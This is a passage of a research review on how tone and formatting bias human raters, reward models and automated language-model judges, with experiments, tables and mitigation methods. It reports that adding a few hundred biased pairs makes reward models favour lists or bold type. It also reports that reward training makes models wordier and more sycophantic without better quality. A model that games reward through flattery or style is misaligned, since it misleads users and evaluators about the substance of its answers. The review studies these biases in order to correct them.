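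Another 158 people received written directions instead of a chatbot and did better than either chatbot group. But the written directions contained every detail, such as the number of towers on the right castle, while both chatbots had instructions to reveal some details only if asked.

This rule also makes it hard to credit the friendly version's success to its tone. The friendly chatbot was told to give local tips and to repeat the directions patiently if a user got confused, while the direct one was told to be "curt" and not to suggest any follow-up questions. Because people had to ask for the missing details, the friendly chatbot may have been more helpful as well as nicer. It also wrote more words per turn. Users sent each version about the same number of messages, although Derner and colleagues suggest that friendliness kept people engaged.

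Ratings of helpfulness did not reflect the difference in success, so an evaluator who collected only these ratings would have missed most of the practical difference between the two versions. When asked whether the chatbot had helped them solve the task effectively, users gave the friendly version 6.16 out of 7 and the direct one 5.98, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p=0.32). Users did not learn whether they had chosen the right building, so they could not take that into account. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied with the conversation but less likely to find the embassy.

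### From decisions to votes

A changed decision is stronger evidence of a changed belief than a higher rating is. People can rate a warm answer five out of five because it is pleasant, but someone who chooses the chatbot's answer, "Asian elephants", has accepted its claim or at least preferred it to the alternatives. Some people may accept an answer just to finish sooner, though.

These decisions, like the missed errors in assertive answers, mostly concern whether a claim is true, not how much information a text contains. Unlike the 2024 study of recommendations, none of the four studies measured how detailed people found the texts, so they cannot show whether apparent detail persuaded people.

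None of these studies used pairwise ratings either. Okoso and colleagues showed each person two versions of a text, one after the other, and asked about the film, proposal or defendant instead of the texts. In the other studies, each person saw only one version of each answer.

An Arena voter who sees "dolphins" in a neutral answer and "elephants" in a warm one knows that at least one is wrong. Someone using only the warm chatbot would have to check its answer to discover an error. If both answers are "elephants", the voter may choose the warm one without believing either.

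We therefore cannot convert the doubled odds of agreeing with a warm chatbot into a number of extra votes. An experimenter could measure both effects by showing people such pairs, recording their votes and then asking which animal they think is correct.

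## Automated judges and reward models

People cannot rate every answer a language model writes during training, so developers have programs do most of the rating. A reward model can learn the human raters' response to tone and pass it on to the next language model. An *automated judge* is a general-purpose language model that rates answers according to written instructions. It can also favour a style for reasons that do not come from human raters.

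### From a rating to a trained model

Most reward models use the formula behind Arena's ranking, but they give a score r to each answer instead of a strength to each model:

> P(raters prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the recorded choices. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the warm basil answer to the plain one. The formula fits their votes if the warm answer scores higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41. This difference is the same whether those raters enjoyed the sympathy or wrongly believed the warm answer was more informative.

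Training on these scores can turn this modest preference into a consistent style. Suppose a language model writes four answers with the same content, each with a 50% chance of being warm, and the developer trains it on the one that scores highest. Because only tone differs, that answer is warm unless all four are plain, which happens one time in 16. About 94% of the training examples are therefore warm, even though 40% of raters preferred the plain version. Real answers also differ in content, which weakens the effect, but changing an answer's style is usually easier than improving its substance. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about layout.

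Some evidence suggests that reward models exaggerate what people want. The four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* learned from the same public preference dataset. On the pairs rewritten to differ in length, they chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, whereas people usually preferred the shorter one. Across the five features tested, having more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

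The training data explain only part of this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, an answer was labelled as the better one 65.5% of the time when only it used a list, and 54.4% of the time when only it used jargon. But length was related to the labels much as it was to people's choices in the experiment, so the labels do not obviously explain why the reward models favoured longer answers.

### A few hundred biased pairs

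Zhang and colleagues tested whether biased data produce a biased reward model. They started with 71,600 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had rated and removed the examples containing lists or bold type. They then added a few pairs of otherwise identical answers in which only the preferred one had a list or bold type. After training, they counted how often the reward model favoured the version with the feature in 200 test pairs. A model with no preference would do so 50% of the time.

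| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold version favoured | List version favoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row represents at most about 500 pairs. The researchers had removed the other lists, so nothing in the data contradicted the added pairs. In ordinary votes, an answer with a list sometimes loses, so it would probably take more biased examples to produce the same effect.

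The researchers then had the language model Llama 3 8B write five answers to each of 59,000 prompts and used the biased reward models to pick the best and worst answers for further training. Llama already used a lot of bold type and lists, and the training made it use them more.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with an existing reward model, and its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words. An automated judge's score for unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74, while its score for quality barely changed, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. When they trained a small Llama model in the same way, its sycophancy score rose from 0.06 to 0.11.

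### Judges that favour their own answers

Automated judges' preferences can differ from those of people. Emoji had almost no effect on Arena's human votes in an analysis that controlled for other features. But when Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs of answers that differed only in emoji, it favoured the version with them 87% of the time. It also favoured exclamation marks 81% of the time and an affirmative tone 89%. Reward models varied much more, with one favouring emoji in 97% of pairs and another in 15%, so the direction of the bias evidently depends on how developers train the model.

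*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that model judges also favored flattery more than people did. Three commercial models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models' choices were closer to people's. GPT-4o, one of the judges, had also written the answers, though it wrote both versions in each pair.

Many automated judges also favour their own answers over those of other models. This is hard to measure, because a judge's own answers may really be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore subtract the win rate that a panel of other models gives the same answers:

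> self-preference = judge's win rate for its own answers − panel's win rate for those answers

For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of a Llama model. The panel gave the same answers 54.5%, so Qwen's rating does not indicate favouritism.

The researchers tested whether style contributes to self-preference by having a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite the judge's and its opponent's answers in the same "attractive" style. Self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points when Llama 3.1 8B was the judge and Llama 3.1 70B was its opponent. It fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points when the larger model was the judge, but with 500 prompts that change could easily be due to chance.

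The smaller judge must therefore have relied partly on style, but some of its bias remained when the answers shared a style. It may also have favoured the claims or examples that it tends to choose, or the rewrites may have left traces of its wording. Some of the remaining apparent bias could also be the panel's error, since the panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons in a separate check.

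### Pairwise choices and single scores

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of using an automated judge, which either compared two answers directly or scored each one separately from 1 to 7. Four open models first judged answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a standard test of chatbots. The researchers then had another model rewrite the losing answer in each pair to be more assertive, wordier or more sycophantic, and counted how often the judge reversed its verdict.

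| Change to the losing answer | Verdicts reversed, pairwise | Verdicts reversed, single scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier and more complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More sycophantic | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The "sycophantic" instruction asked for courtesy and encouragement rather than agreement with the user, so it is close to a test of warmth. The assertive one asked for a tone "leaving no room for doubt", which encourages the model to remove hedges, although the model was also told not to alter facts. The researchers did not include neutral rewrites for comparison, so some reversals may have come from general polishing, which would affect both columns but not necessarily equally.

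Scores given to one answer at a time might be less affected by tone only because they are coarse. In a second test, both answers followed every formatting instruction in the prompt, and one had an added feature such as assertiveness. The judges gave the two answers identical scores in 85–93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. Such coarse scores could also hide small differences in substance.

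A third test partly addresses this objection. The researchers altered one answer so that it broke one, two or three instructions, then made it more assertive. Pairwise judges became much worse at choosing the answer that followed the instructions, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two. Judges that scored each answer separately did about as well as before. Their scores were therefore sensitive enough to reflect a broken instruction, and assertiveness affected them less than it affected the pairwise choices.

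The experiment had no human raters, so we can't assume people would behave the same way. Comparing answers might even help people focus on substance, as the evaluability hypothesis suggests, though they can check whether an answer has exactly three paragraphs without comparing it to another. A fair test would give people the same pairs in both formats.

### High marks for style

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues compared automated judges' preferences with models' scores on SOS-Bench, which they assembled from 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction-following and safety. The benchmark has more than 150,000 items with known answers. They concluded that the judges' preferences do not correlate with these scores.

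Part of the evidence comes from training Llama 3 8B first on example answers and then on preferences. This table shows how many points the preference training changed each measure, for three sets of example answers. "Judge's score" is the win rate against a fixed opponent in Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a GPT-4 model judges the answers.

| First training set | Judge's score | Knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety |
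|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The judge's score rose in all three cases while knowledge fell. The changes in instruction-following are within the margins of error. Safety improved in every case, and it improved most where the judge's score rose most. These cases therefore fit the paper's conclusion about knowledge better than its conclusion about safety. The fall in knowledge does not prove that the judge made mistakes, because a model can lose some factual knowledge and still write better answers to the 500 questions in Arena-Hard-Auto.

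The researchers also altered the best-scoring model's answers. Adding one important factual error to each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The researchers told the rewriting model not to change any factual claims. This is clear evidence that tone can outweigh accuracy for an automated judge, but the changes differ in size, because the sarcasm runs through the whole answer and the error affects one fact. People might dislike the sarcastic answers just as much, but the experiment did not include human raters.

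When Feuer and colleagues told judges to compare answers on five named qualities as well as overall, models' average style scores correlated with their overall scores at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. The researchers interpret this as judges giving style too much weight. But the same judge gave all the scores, so its overall impression may have determined the style score, as in the halo effect.

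### The same research paper in two tones

The most detailed test of tone in automated judging is the October 2026 experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR conference submissions, half of them accepted, changing one dimension at a time. One pair of versions differed in confidence. The other differed in whether the English read like that of native or non-native academic writers, without introducing grammatical mistakes. Six models then reviewed the versions one at a time, rating each from 1 to 10. The first two columns below show how often each version of a pair received the higher rating, and the remaining cases were ties.

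| Automated reviewer | Confident / cautious version higher | Native-like / non-native-like version higher | Average rating, confident / cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% / 8% | 17% / 14% | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% / 6% | 19% / 21% | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% / 27% | 33% / 32% | 4.7 / 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% / 9% | 24% / 19% | 7.2 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% / 10% | 19% / 17% | 8.0 / 7.7 |
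| GLM 4.7 | 55% / 19% | 37% / 34% | 6.1 / 5.3 |

All six reviewers rated the confident version significantly higher. The average differences were under one point, but some papers were close to the acceptance threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

With ordinary instructions, native-like English made no significant difference to any reviewer's overall ratings, although four of the six gave native-like papers slightly better marks for clarity. The difference in style was still noticeable. When the researchers told the reviewers to give substantial weight to style, four significantly favoured the native-like versions, GPT-5.5 by nearly seven to one.

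The content checks were all automatic. The confident versions scored 0.965 out of 1 for factual consistency with the original, and the cautious versions scored 0.895. The cautious score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedges and words such as "clearly" before comparing the texts. They treat hedges as style, but a reviewer who rates a paper lower because it claims less is responding to a difference in content.

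That defence does not work for the ratings of evidence. The reviewers rated how convincingly the experiments supported the claims, and a weaker claim needs less support. The cautious versions should therefore have scored at least as well as the confident ones, but all six reviewers scored them lower.

Further tests show that heavy hedging caused most of the effect. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the ratings from all three reviewers tested. Removing emphatic words from the confident versions made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and adding such words to the cautious versions lowered the ratings. All six reviewers rated the cautious versions below the authors' originals, but only two rated the confident versions above the originals, and two rated them below. An author would therefore gain little by sounding bolder than usual. Human raters in the study by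 Hosking and colleagues may also have reacted more to caution than to assertiveness.

These reviewers gave single-answer ratings, which had seemed fairly resistant to tone in the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, but scoring one text at a time evidently does not make a judge immune. The quality of a research paper is much more open to interpretation than compliance with formatting instructions, which gives a judge something definite to check.

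### Training a reward model to ignore style

A direct remedy is to give the reward model two versions of an answer that differ only in style and label them a tie. If Δ is the difference between their scores, training then minimizes

> −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is smallest when Δ is zero. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried this with paraphrases. They also trained on pairs that differed in real quality, such as factual accuracy, so that the reward model would not learn to ignore everything. Adding tied pairs made the reward models more robust than training on the quality pairs alone.

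They warn that if a paraphrase changes the content, labeling the pair a tie trains the reward model to ignore a real difference. Their preferred method attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question instead of rewriting answers for style. Neither answer is then relevant, so a tie is correct however they differ. With one base model, this method reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 82.5% for an earlier method and 81.2% for ordinary training. With another base model, it scored 3.1 points lower than the earlier method on difficult chat questions, although its overall average was higher.

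*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes a different method, which adds an unwanted feature to the losing answer and keeps the label. The two answers in such a pair also differ in content, but the reward model learns that a feature such as jargon does not make an answer win. Training on these pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. Most of the improvement was for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original reward models had chosen lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so the training moved them away from people's preferences.

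More recent results for this kind of training are modest. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned five reward models on pairs in which they had changed one attribute, such as length or confidence. They then tested the models on Arena votes in which style favoured the losing answer. Average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 37.0%, but one model got worse.

They did better by editing the last step of the reward model, which computes the score as r = w·h + b. Here h is a list of numbers representing the answer, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. If c is the direction in which h changes with the attribute, the new weights are

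> w′ = w − λ (w·c / c·c) c

and λ sets how much of the attribute's influence to remove. Combining several such edits raised accuracy on the same votes to 50.8%. That is no better than guessing, so the edited models had mostly stopped favouring the losing answer without becoming able to identify the winner. The edit also helped in training. With the edited reward model, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and their quality score was 4.53 instead of 4.29.

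Corrections can also go too far or have side effects. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some reward models trained on data curated against long answers preferred short wrong answers to longer correct ones. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) gave some training pairs more weight than others. This improved accuracy by 14.2 points where style pointed to the wrong answer, but made the reward model worse on some safety questions. Deleting the biased examples instead substantially reduced general accuracy in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025).

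Training a reward model to ignore tone does the most harm when users care about the tone itself. A tie between the warm and neutral peppermint answers is the right label for a reward model that should measure medical accuracy. But someone in pain may reasonably prefer the warm one, and a reward model that scores them equally does not encourage the language model to offer sympathy. RewardBench would not reveal this loss, because it counts one answer in each pair as correct and does not record which tone a particular user wanted. Developers could instead train on the share of people who prefer each tone when the content is the same. That would preserve a real preference, but choosing the highest-scoring answers could still exaggerate it. A reward model that also uses what each user has asked for could avoid this exaggeration.
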